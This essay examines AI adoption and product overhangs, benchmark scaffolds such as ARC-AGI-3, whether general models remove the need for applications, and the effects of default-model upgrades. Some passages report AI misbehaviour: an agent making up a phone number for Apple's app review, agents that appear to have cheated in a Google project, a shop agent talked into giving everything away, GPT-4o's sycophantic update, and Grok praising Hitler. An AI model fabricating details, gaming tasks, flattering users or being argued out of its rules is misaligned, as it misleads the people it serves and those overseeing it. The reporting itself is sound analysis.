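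The difference came largely from users no longer having to choose a model. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 used a router to send each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman presented the router as a remedy for the confusing list of models. The router was broken for much of launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even so, within days at least seven times as many free users were using reasoning models, and most of them didn't have to learn anything to do so.

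The router probably wasn't the only cause of the increase. OpenAI raised its limits on reasoning for subscribers at about the same time, and a famous new release attracts curious people. OpenAI also had limited computing power. Dataconomy (2025) quotes Altman's warning that the company would have to make "capacity tradeoffs", for example between existing users and new ones. If every free user had discovered reasoning models in the spring of 2025, OpenAI might not have been able to serve them all, so part of the overhang may never have been available.

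Narayanan and Kapoor treat the episode as a success for product work. Their guide to AI as Normal Technology calls GPT-5 a good example of developers shifting their emphasis from models to products, and the model switcher "a big deal for everyday users". Most of those users lost it after four months, when OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan than Plus, according to a release note of 11 December 2025 quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. They went back to a fast model by default and had to select reasoning by hand, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

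The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises WIRED's reporting on the reasons for the rollback. A source familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred ordinary chat. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI still listed a fast model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the default for these users, with a separate option called Think.

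OpenAI had a financial reason to blame its users' tastes, and the claim about daily use rests on one anonymous source. But if this account is right, many people had access to better answers for four months and didn't think they were worth the wait. A count of unused capability doesn't distinguish these people from those who never knew that reasoning models existed. A better menu can help people who didn't know about the models, but those who didn't want to wait need faster models or harder questions.

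### How much depends on the scaffold

Testers can also underestimate a model's capability because of the layer around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes, compared with people playing for the first time.

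*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports results for OpenAI's flagship model with two scaffolds, or harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier part of a long session into a shorter record (compaction).

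| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than without the adapter at the highest. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

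OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained why the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played the benchmark's games so badly. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

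The Astra result shows that the same model can perform very differently depending on what it's allowed to remember. It doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are missing a large reserve of capability, because OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. The Standard harness was behind these products in this respect. The product overhang is with other developers, some of whom still build on OpenAI's older programming interface. OpenAI advises them to stop using it, partly for this reason.

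The scores also don't show that the scaffold alone produced the gains, since the same two settings took Sol to only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol scored using the Standard harness. With the same harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement from a new model. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

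Outsiders can get large gains too. NVIDIA connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to an agent system called AVO, which keeps a lasting memory and uses a supervisor program to redirect the agent when it gets stuck. Together they completed all 183 levels of the published games with a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported a score of 30.2% for the model. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, since the reasoning settings and test conditions also differed. AVO's designers could also study the published games, but NVIDIA first built the system to speed up code for graphics processors, so it is less likely to be just a collection of tricks for puzzle games.

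Memory matters more than usual in a game that lasts hundreds of moves. On programming tasks, the gains from better scaffolds are often smaller. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 23.2% of the problems with one scaffold and 38.8% with another. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores with different scaffolds ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that difference may come from the models. Upgrading the model inside one scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

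A company's own scaffold doesn't always get more out of its model than a simpler one does. METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's own simpler scaffolds, one of which just lets the agent act, look at the result and act again.

The choice of scaffold can affect cost more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by up to 40 times. A capability that costs 40 times too much is effectively unavailable to most customers, so cutting the cost can make it available without any gain in accuracy.

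Researchers also use AI to improve scaffolds automatically, but the reported benchmark gains call for some caution. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an improved scaffold let a small open model, Qwen3-8B, beat a version four times its size on questions that require combining several documents. But the small model did worse on the harder questions than it had with the original scaffold. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) notes that some teams tune a scaffold on the same kind of benchmark tasks they later report, and cites evidence that tuning doesn't reliably beat letting the model try several times on the same budget. Some of the apparent product overhang in these studies may come from extra attempts.

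### If all models stopped improving today

If no company could release a better model from today, but people kept building products and learning to use them, any further value would come from existing models rather than future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even with no capability beyond today's, the social effects of AI three to five years from now are "anyone's guess".

The survey by Bick and colleagues allows a rough economic estimate. In spring 2026, the 39.2% of workers who used AI saved an average of about 5.5% of their hours. If all other workers used AI as much and as well as current users do, output per hour would be about 5.5% higher than without AI, compared with 2.2% now.

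That calculation leaves out deeper use and new products. A generous upper figure can be based on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office-type tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 could complete about 70% of them to the standard of an industry expert. If AI assisted with 70% of all working hours and saved 26% of the time on that work, as it does now on the work it assists, output per hour would be 22% higher.

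The saving has grown by about half a percentage point a year since late 2024, or about a third each year in proportional terms. The table shows how long each gain would take if either pace continued.

| Point reached | Gain in output per hour | Same points each year | Same proportion each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worker uses AI as current users do | 5.5% | About 7 years | About 3 years |
| AI assists with 70% of all hours | 22% | About 40 years | About 8 years |

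The last row uses an optimistic figure for how far AI can spread, because much work is physical and GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions. Its figure for time saved may be too low, since an AI system that finishes a whole task saves more than a quarter of the time. Both rows use growth rates from a period when models were improving quickly, so growth after a freeze would probably be slower. Gains would continue for a while if past gains came mostly from people's growing experience, but would flatten early if they came mostly from better models, as Demirer and colleagues think.

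A small version of the freeze would help settle this. A firm could keep one group of staff on an old model for two years, give them every new tool built around it, and compare them with colleagues who get each new model. Researchers could also rerun an old model with each year's best scaffold. The GPT-4o results suggest that a better scaffold can add about 15 points on a programming benchmark, but they don't show when the gains stop.

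Cherny's favourite precedent is the tractor, invented in the 1890s. Cherny says tractors came to outnumber horses on American farms in the 1960s, but the US Department of Agriculture dates this to 1954, counting mules as well. Either way, it took about 60 years or more, and that delay includes decades of improvement to the machine. Early tractors were expensive, and might work for wheat but not for corn. If tractors had stayed as they were in the 1890s, they might never have replaced horses.

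Developers now hesitate to spend a year on a product that the next model might make unnecessary, and customers have a reason to wait. If models stopped improving, both could commit. But some of the money now going into AI depends on the expectation of better models, so product work would lose part of its funding along with the research.

### Slow pace or sudden release?

On one interpretation, a large overhang supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Models improved but people didn't use the improvement, so products and users must be setting the pace. The case of reasoning models fits this interpretation well, since even the automatic switch didn't make free users want slower answers.

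On the other interpretation, an overhang is capability that one good product could release all at once. Slow effects so far would then be weak evidence about next year. Claude Code fits this interpretation, and so does a more recent launch. The Next Web (2026) reports that use of OpenAI's agentic tools rose about 2.5 times in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, the model behind its new product ChatGPT Work. Codex went from 6 million weekly users on 12 July to roughly 8 million by the middle of the month.

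These are OpenAI's own counts, and Altman had repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage people. The launch included a new model as well as a new product, so we can't tell how much unused capability the product alone brought into use. Claude Code has the same problem, because Anthropic kept improving its underlying model. A cleaner example would be a product that spread within weeks while running on a model that had been available for a year.

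Unused capability seems most likely to come into use suddenly where one person can adopt the tool, check its output and keep the benefit without asking anyone. Programmers can do this more often than most people, which may be why the examples keep coming from software. When using a capability requires a hospital to change its procedures or a court to accept a new kind of document, a better product removes only the first obstacle. OpenAI says more than a million people now use Codex for work outside software. What they do with it over the next year will be better evidence than another jump in use among programmers.

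## Do general-purpose models remove the need to build applications?

Product overhangs exist because somebody has to build a product before most people can use what a model can do. If a model could do any task as soon as someone described it, nobody would have to build products, and the innovation stage of Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme would disappear. They consider this possibility using what they call the ladder of generality.

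### The ladder of generality

Each rung of the ladder is a more general kind of computing that reduces the programming a new task needs. For example, a company might want to send every customer complaint to the right department. Before programmable computers, somebody would have had to build a machine for the job. With a programmable computer, the company needs only a program, but a programmer has to write rules for recognising a complaint about billing. With machine learning, the programmer supplies thousands of correctly sorted complaints, and an algorithm extracts the rules. A foundation model, which has already learned from broad data, may need only a few examples, and today's chatbots may need only a short description of the departments.

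If every rung reduces the effort of developing applications, the top one might be an artificial general intelligence that does everything without them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this conclusion "tempting" in a passage that Alexander quotes in his AI Futures Project reply. Others have seriously predicted it. In January 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh published "The End of Programming" in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. According to Slashdot, he expected AI systems that people train instead of program to replace most software, and AI to write any simple programs still needed.

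Welsh made two predictions. The first is that the model will do the task itself, with no application. The second is that people will still use applications, but a model will write them at almost no cost. The evidence for the second is much stronger.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the effort has fallen sharply in some areas, but they don't see the same trend in "highly consequential, real-world applications", where developers can't easily simulate the task and mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan adds a comparison with electricity in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, published in AI as Normal Technology. People use electricity through appliances that somebody had to invent, and he thinks programmers have benefited so much from language models because of coding agents, which are products.

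The comparison works less well for chatbots. A kettle only boils water, but someone can use the same chat window to translate a letter and plan a week's meals. ChatGPT is still a product, and OpenAI had to build its file uploads and web search, but it does jobs that developers would once have built separate products to do. General models have therefore reduced the number of applications people need, but it is less clear that they have removed the need altogether.

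### Translation, chess and driving

Narayanan and Kapoor compare three tasks to show where the ladder works. Developers of translation software used to collect huge numbers of matching sentences for each pair of languages, but now they can get a usable translator by asking a language model to translate. The text contains most of what the model needs, and a clumsy sentence in a holiday email does little harm. Somebody still has to check the translation of a contract or a medicine leaflet.

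AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, is their example of a system that needed almost no knowledge of its task. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, the program started from random play and the basic rules, and became the strongest player in history at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It overtook the best existing chess program after about four hours.

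Self-driving cars went through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. But this took over two decades, because developers had to try each improvement on real roads and could expand the trials only as far as safety allowed. Developers can also simulate driving, but a simulator contains only what somebody thought to include, so it can miss problems that appear in real use. In an example Steve Newman gives in Second Thoughts, idle cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, crowded together while waiting in a car park and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

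| Task | What the system learns from | Cost of a mistake while learning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Text that people have already written | Almost none | A prompt, once a general model exists |
| Chess | Games against itself | None | Hours |
| Driving | Trips on real roads, as well as simulation | Possibly a death | Over two decades |

The contrast between hours and decades is somewhat unfair. AlphaZero's few hours cover only the final training run and leave out the research on chess programs that began in the 1950s, whereas the two decades cover the whole development of self-driving cars, including the hardware and the permission to use public roads. Comparing one round of learning in each case is fairer, and the difference is still enormous.

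When Newman wrote in the spring of 2025, Waymo didn't offer trips on freeways or in snow. In November 2025 it began offering freeway trips to some passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. As of late 2026, no company offers driverless rides everywhere and in all weather. People in several cities can ride without a driver, but developers have had to extend the service one set of conditions at a time.

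### Would a faster learner need fewer years?

The time a system takes to learn from experience is roughly

learning time = (*N* × *t*) / *m*

where *N* is the number of trials it needs, *t* is how long one trial takes, and *m* is how many can run at once. AlphaZero needed a huge *N*, but a game took moments and thousands could run in parallel. With cars, an hour of driving takes an hour, and safety limits *m*.

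In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander raises an objection about *N*. He says teenagers learn to drive with far less practice than AI, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He expects AI's data efficiency, or how much it learns from each example, to improve along with its other skills. He sees no reason for it to stop at the human level, since people's data efficiency varies by orders of magnitude.

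He is right that nothing in the history of self-driving cars sets a lower limit on *N*. But a developer also has to show that the car is safe, and a better learner doesn't make that much quicker. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 80 million miles. If an AI driver were exactly as dangerous, the chance of its covering *n* miles without a death would be

e^(−*n* / 80 million)

To show from deaths alone, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer than the average driver, a company would need to drive them about 240 million miles without a death. A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take nearly five years. Ten thousand cars would take about six months, but few regulators would allow that many unproven cars on the road. Less serious crashes are far more common, so they provide useful evidence sooner.

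Alexander could reply that nobody asks this of a teenager, but an examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because we know a lot about how people who drive well for half an hour behave afterwards. A fault in the software could also appear in the whole fleet at once, rather than in one car. If researchers came to understand AI drivers as well as we understand human ones, a short test might be enough for AI drivers too, but reaching that understanding would take more than data efficiency.

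Alexander suggests that a sufficiently efficient system could learn a great deal of social knowledge from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations. It probably could learn what people ask and how they react to the answers. But most conversations end before anybody knows whether the advice worked. If a manager asks how to reorganise a department, the result comes a year later and probably never reaches the model. Even a system that learned perfectly from every conversation would lack these outcomes unless somebody built a product to collect them.

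*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds a tension in Narayanan's position. It cites an interview in which he describes AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most big decisions, and argues that such systems would seem to need the data efficiency of human beings. If Narayanan does expect such systems, poor data efficiency can't be a lasting reason for slow products. The argument would then have to rest on the cost of trials and the difficulty of proving safety, which explain slow products much better for cars than for translation.

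### Building with very few people

In software, one person with AI agents can now do work that used to need a team. AI agents directed by one engineer took 11 days to port the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust. If the new version is about as long as the old one, reviewing it at 500 lines an hour would take one person about 134 eight-hour days, so the engineer must have relied on automated checks for most of the code.

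Porting is unusually well suited to AI because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Developers can run both on the same input and compare the outputs. Bun's developers had spent years deciding how it should behave, and the agents didn't have to repeat that work. The port is strong evidence that rewriting software has become cheap, but much weaker evidence that designing a new product has.

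Kapoor and Narayanan have tested whether an agent could take a product all the way to public release. They run CRUX, a project for what they call open-world evaluations, with researchers from universities, government and industry. In each evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks in real conditions. People may step in when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test, such as a CAPTCHA. The researchers then study the records of what it did instead of averaging hundreds of automatic scores. They want to know the most an agent can do with enough money and help, because what is possible today under good conditions may soon be common.

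In the first test described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they were more interested in the steps needed to publish it. The agent had to sign the app digitally, put a privacy policy on a web page, fill in Apple's forms and take the app through review. It succeeded, and anyone with an iPhone could see the app in the store.

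The agent made two errors. It forgot where certain credentials were stored, and a person had to intervene. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review process. The second error didn't require intervention, but it is more worrying because a reviewer who called the number wouldn't have reached anybody responsible for the app.

The test cost about $1,000. Development and submission took only $25, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Kapoor and colleagues think the cost could have been far lower, and a cheap program could presumably have done the checking. The total also excludes the time of Apple's reviewers. The group told Apple about the result four weeks before publication, and warned that app stores may soon have to deal with large numbers of submissions from agents.

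This was one run, with a simple app. Kapoor and colleagues say that such a test shows what an agent can do under favourable conditions, not how often it would succeed. The result is somewhat more credible because two of them are known for arguing that AI's effects will be slow, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the agent's success.

### What people still had to do

Other projects of this kind needed more help than their headlines suggest. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues found from Google's account that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. The scaffold gave agents specialised roles, including one to prevent cheating, which Google's team had added after agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run. Google didn't define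 what counted as human intervention, and released neither the prompt nor the code.

Rabanser and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the agents had copied existing code, since operating systems are a common student project and many are online. They give Google credit for publishing the exact cost. But with so much undisclosed, nobody can compare $916.92 with the cost of a human team, because the price excludes the work of the people who wrote the prompt and designed the scaffold.

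Kapoor and colleagues describe further examples in the newsletter version of their paper. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but the project needed a substantial scaffold, and the agents struggled with subtle violations of the language's rules. At Cursor, which makes a code editor, Wilson Lin coordinated hundreds of agents for a week to build a web browser. They wrote over a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public.

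Anthropic's test of an AI shopkeeper illustrates why work that isn't mainly code can still require building an application. Working with the company Andon Labs, Anthropic had an agent based on Claude manage stock and set prices for a small shop in its office. The agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, hallucination and excessive discounts. A later version made a profit each week, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving everything away. The model could already answer customers and set prices, but somebody has to build discount rules that customers can't argue away.

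The laboratories employ people to do similar work for customers. Forward-deployed engineers are software engineers who work for the supplier but spend much of their time with a customer, adapting the technology to its business. The data-analysis company Palantir made the role well known. The AI as Normal Technology guide puts OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers in the third stage, where they help with the difficulties of early adoption, but much of their work is product development. For a model to advise a farmer about pesticides, for example, an engineer would have to connect it to records of the field and the crop and make sure it follows the rules for each chemical.

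OpenAI wouldn't need to send engineers to a tractor maker if general models made applications unnecessary. But these engineers may be needed only for the first few customers in each industry. Once one of them has connected a model to one company's farm records, OpenAI or another company can sell that connection to the next customer. If the number of engineers per customer falls as the customer base grows, the work is turning into ordinary products, and if it doesn't, each customer still needs custom work.

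Cost is another reason to keep building specialised tools. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory, estimated that a model for one task could be 100 or 1,000 times more efficient than the general models of the time. Suppose the company with the complaints receives ten million a year and a general model costs one cent per complaint, or $100,000 a year. A specialised model that is 100 times cheaper would cost $1,000 a year, so it would be worth spending $30,000 to build. If the general model's price fell to a tenth of a cent, the specialised model would save only $9,000 a year and take more than three years to pay off. Lower prices for general models can therefore remove the need for some applications that would still be worth building if the models only became more capable.

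The need for reliability is a reason to keep building applications. Hazy Research also pointed out that going from 85% to 99% accuracy means cutting errors fifteenfold. A general model may get a developer to 85% with almost no effort, but because of the capability-reliability gap, people still have to do most of the remaining work.

### Does the work vanish or move?

In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan divides software work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the product, which includes testing, maintenance and fitting it into customers' systems. He thinks AI is compressing only the middle layer, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. By the bottleneck formula, doing that third instantly would let developers finish at most 1.5 times as many projects. Narayanan expects the other two layers to grow, so the gain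 could be smaller.

His figure of one third is a rough guess, but the projects above fit the pattern. In Google's case, people put their effort into a very long prompt, which served as a specification. The agent in the CRUX test wrote the app for $25 and then waited for Apple to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay that people's jobs would increasingly consist of specifying tasks and overseeing AI. They compared this with outsourcing, where clients often find that stating exactly what they want is a surprisingly large part of the job.

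Specification and checking may not stay with people. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers had already taken over much of the checking. Eric Drexler goes further in AI Prospects' *The Platform*, arguing that advancing AI can eventually speed up every stage, from design through deployment to adapting a system after people have used it. Narayanan doubts this because AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify. This argument seems right about deciding what to build, since a test can show that a program runs but not that it was the right program to build. It is less convincing for integration, because software that fails to connect to a customer's records usually fails visibly.

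The scaffold can also shrink. Developers may build an elaborate memory system around one model and find that the next needs only a simpler version. But GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on which harness it used, so the best model available in late 2026 still needs one.

Narayanan offers a rule for when a general model is enough. He says that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work or run without supervision, in any combination of two but not all three. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a human driver, but they can't do anything else, and they took over twenty years of product work to develop. A chatbot that comments on a doctor's treatment plan is general-purpose and the stakes are high, so the doctor has to check what it writes. An agent that sorts someone's holiday photos can be general-purpose and unsupervised because a mistake hardly matters.

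For tasks like the last one, the product stage can disappear. When Cherny asked his early version of Claude Code what music he was listening to, the model wrote a script to find out, and nobody had to design, sell or maintain it. Cherny could tell for himself whether the answer was right. Once other people depend on the software, somebody has to find out what they need and take responsibility for its mistakes. The gap between commits and releases that Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub is still the closest measure of how much of that work remains.

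## Is a model upgrade inside an existing product instant diffusion?

Technologies spread slowly partly because people have to hear about them, get hold of them and decide to try them. A developer whose product already has users can skip these steps by replacing the model inside it. ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users to nearly 800 million during 2025, according to Epoch AI (2025), and has since passed a billion. When OpenAI changes the default model, those people ask their usual kinds of questions and get answers from the new model without buying or installing anything, and many of them don't know the model has changed.

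A factory owner who wanted a better electric motor had to pay for it, stop the machines and fit it. If a new AI method can reach a billion people overnight, invention and diffusion seem to happen on the same day, at least for people who already use the product. This objection doesn't depend on curiosity about a new app, which may explain ChatGPT's first 100 million users, because these people already use the product habitually.

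### Availability and use

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this in their essay, writing that "adoption is about software use, not availability". This reasoning is behind their later slogan that deployment is not diffusion. They still held the view in November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change would limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities would.

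The answer works well for a new product or feature, which people still have to fit into their habits, but less well for an upgrade. Somebody who has asked ChatGPT for recipes for two years can get better recipes without changing any habits.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has changed something. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they write that they first dismissed the feeling of unusually fast AI adoption as a cognitive bias but later decided they were wrong. The cost and slowness that held back home internet use in the 1990s were a nuisance, but they also gave people time to learn, often at work or at a friend's house.

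That buffer is gone, so people have to keep deciding whether to use each new capability, and ignoring AI has become "somewhat of an active choice". Narayanan and Kapoor still think this makes diffusion only slightly faster, because access was just one of many steps.

But the guide describes people who face too many decisions, whereas an upgrade to a default model removes the decision, so even users who would have declined the new model get it. For the things people already do with AI, more of the buffer is lost than Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

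### Better answers and new uses

A model upgrade can change an assistant's tone, its assumptions and the quality of its answers to questions people already ask, without those people choosing the upgrade. People still have to decide to bring the assistant new tasks, delegate work they used to do themselves, or redesign a job around it.

A simple sum separates the two kinds of gain. Let *h* be the amount of work people use AI for, measured in the hours it would take without AI, and let *r* be the share of that time AI saves. The time saved is *h* × *r*. Suppose an upgrade raises the share from *r*₁ to *r*₂, and people later extend their use from *h*₁ to *h*₂. The total gain is

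*h*₂*r*₂ − *h*₁*r*₁ = *h*₁(*r*₂ − *r*₁) + *r*₂(*h*₂ − *h*₁)

The part that begins with *h*₁ is the improvement on work people already give to AI, and it can arrive on the day of the upgrade. The part that begins with *r*₂ comes from work they newly give to AI, and it arrives only as fast as they decide to hand that work over.

The first two rows of the table come from the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which gives actual values for the last two years. The other two rows are invented to show what an upgrade might do.

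| For every 100 hours Americans work | Work they use AI for (hours it would take without AI) | Share of that time saved | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 5.5 | 26% | 1.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 8.5 | 26% | 2.2 |
| Same uses, better model | 8.5 | 35% | 3.0 |
| Better model, many new uses | 30 | 35% | 10.5 |

Developers replaced the models in the main chatbots several times between the end of 2024 and spring 2026, but the share of time people saved when using AI stayed at about 26%. On these figures, all of the growth in total time saved came from people using AI for more of their work. This suggests that upgrades don't deliver large benefits by themselves.

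This evidence isn't conclusive, because the survey may be too imprecise to detect a modest improvement. Newcomers may also save less time than experienced users, which would lower the average while better models raised it. Some of the benefit may be better work in the same time, which the survey doesn't measure. Better models may also be the reason people brought more work to AI, though they still had to decide to bring it.

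Time savings might not jump on the day of an upgrade, because users first have to learn how far they can rely on the new model. A lawyer who checks every citation an AI tool gives her will spend just as long checking when the new model invents fewer of them. She saves that time only once she has learned that she can safely check less. An upgrade can even slow her down, because she had learned where the old model tended to make mistakes and the new one may make them elsewhere.

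If an upgrade raised the saving from 26% to 35%, Americans would immediately save another 0.8 hours in every 100, about as much as they gained in the year and a half to spring 2026. That is less than a tenth of the gain from the better model and the new uses together, but the immediate part grows as people use AI more. If they already used it for 30 hours' worth of work, the same upgrade would save 2.7 extra hours at once. So "slightly faster" may be a fair description of the early years of AI but not of later years, when an upgrade would improve a much larger share of everyone's work.

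The evidence on new uses mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an August 2026 column, argues that a model can become far more powerful without most users noticing. It cites a global workforce survey by the consultancy PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. The survey was almost certainly done before use of OpenAI's agents jumped that summer, so the 6% is probably out of date. Even so, far more people had access to agents than used them, just as most ChatGPT users had not used the reasoning models available to them.

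Hours of use are an imperfect measure of an upgrade's effect, because a technology can matter a lot even when people spend very little time on it. In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander makes this point by noting that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. An upgrade that changed the quality of a few important answers could do more good or harm than the table suggests.

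### Three changes that nobody chose

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made some answers worse. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

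The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's responses on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

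OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch this. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users therefore had no chance to refuse the new model, and little reason to suspect that ChatGPT's responses to their plans had changed.

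OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. All of them could have encountered the new personality, but nobody has published a count of those it harmed. Fortune (2025) reported experts' view that sycophancy had no easy fix and affected the whole industry. Restoring the old version removed the worst behaviour, but probably not the underlying sycophancy.

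Grok's failure on X that July was faster still. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company changed some code at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally gave Grok old instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok began to echo extremist posts and praise Hitler, sometimes without prompting. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

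This wasn't a model upgrade, if xAI's explanation is right. The company moved from Grok 3 to Grok 4 only on 9 July, after the failure. Old code may not have been the only cause, since PolitiFact reports that xAI had rewritten Grok's published instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Either way, a few lines of text changed what a chatbot said to people all over X within hours, so a developer can change a product's behaviour that quickly without a new model.

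Web search is the clearest case, because people didn't even have to open a chatbot. In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results for searchers in the United States. By mid-2025 it claimed two billion monthly users for the feature. That figure mainly measures deployment, because it counts everyone who was shown a summary, whether or not they wanted it or relied on it.

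Behaviour does seem to have changed, though. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a page with an AI summary, against 15% of visits to a page without one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question, and people may click less on those anyway. But if even half of the difference is due to the summaries, a change of default altered a common habit without anybody deciding to adopt AI, and websites lost visitors because of a choice that neither they nor the visitors had made.

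### Do side effects spread faster than benefits?

In all three cases the unwanted effects spread at the speed of deployment. A change of default can spread benefits just as quickly. If the April update had made ChatGPT better at telling people when to see a doctor, that improvement would have reached the same users over the same weekend. Speed depends on whether people have to do something new, and harms tend to spread faster only because more of the benefits require it. A firm has to reorganise its work to get the most out of an agent, for example, while a chatbot can flatter its users without any change on their part.

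Users are also less likely to notice this kind of harm. A programmer soon finds out that a new model writes broken code, but someone whose chatbot has become more agreeable may feel that the conversation went well, as OpenAI's test users apparently did. That is a reason to distrust early approval as a sign that an upgrade is safe.

Four days of flattery can push someone into a bad decision, but other harms take longer. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, presumably builds up over months. A company can also withdraw an upgrade as quickly as it released it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that X's millions of users helped it to identify the problem and update the model quickly. The claim is self-serving but has some merit, because a fault that millions of people see is hard to miss. Sycophancy is harder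 to spot, since much of it happens in private conversations.

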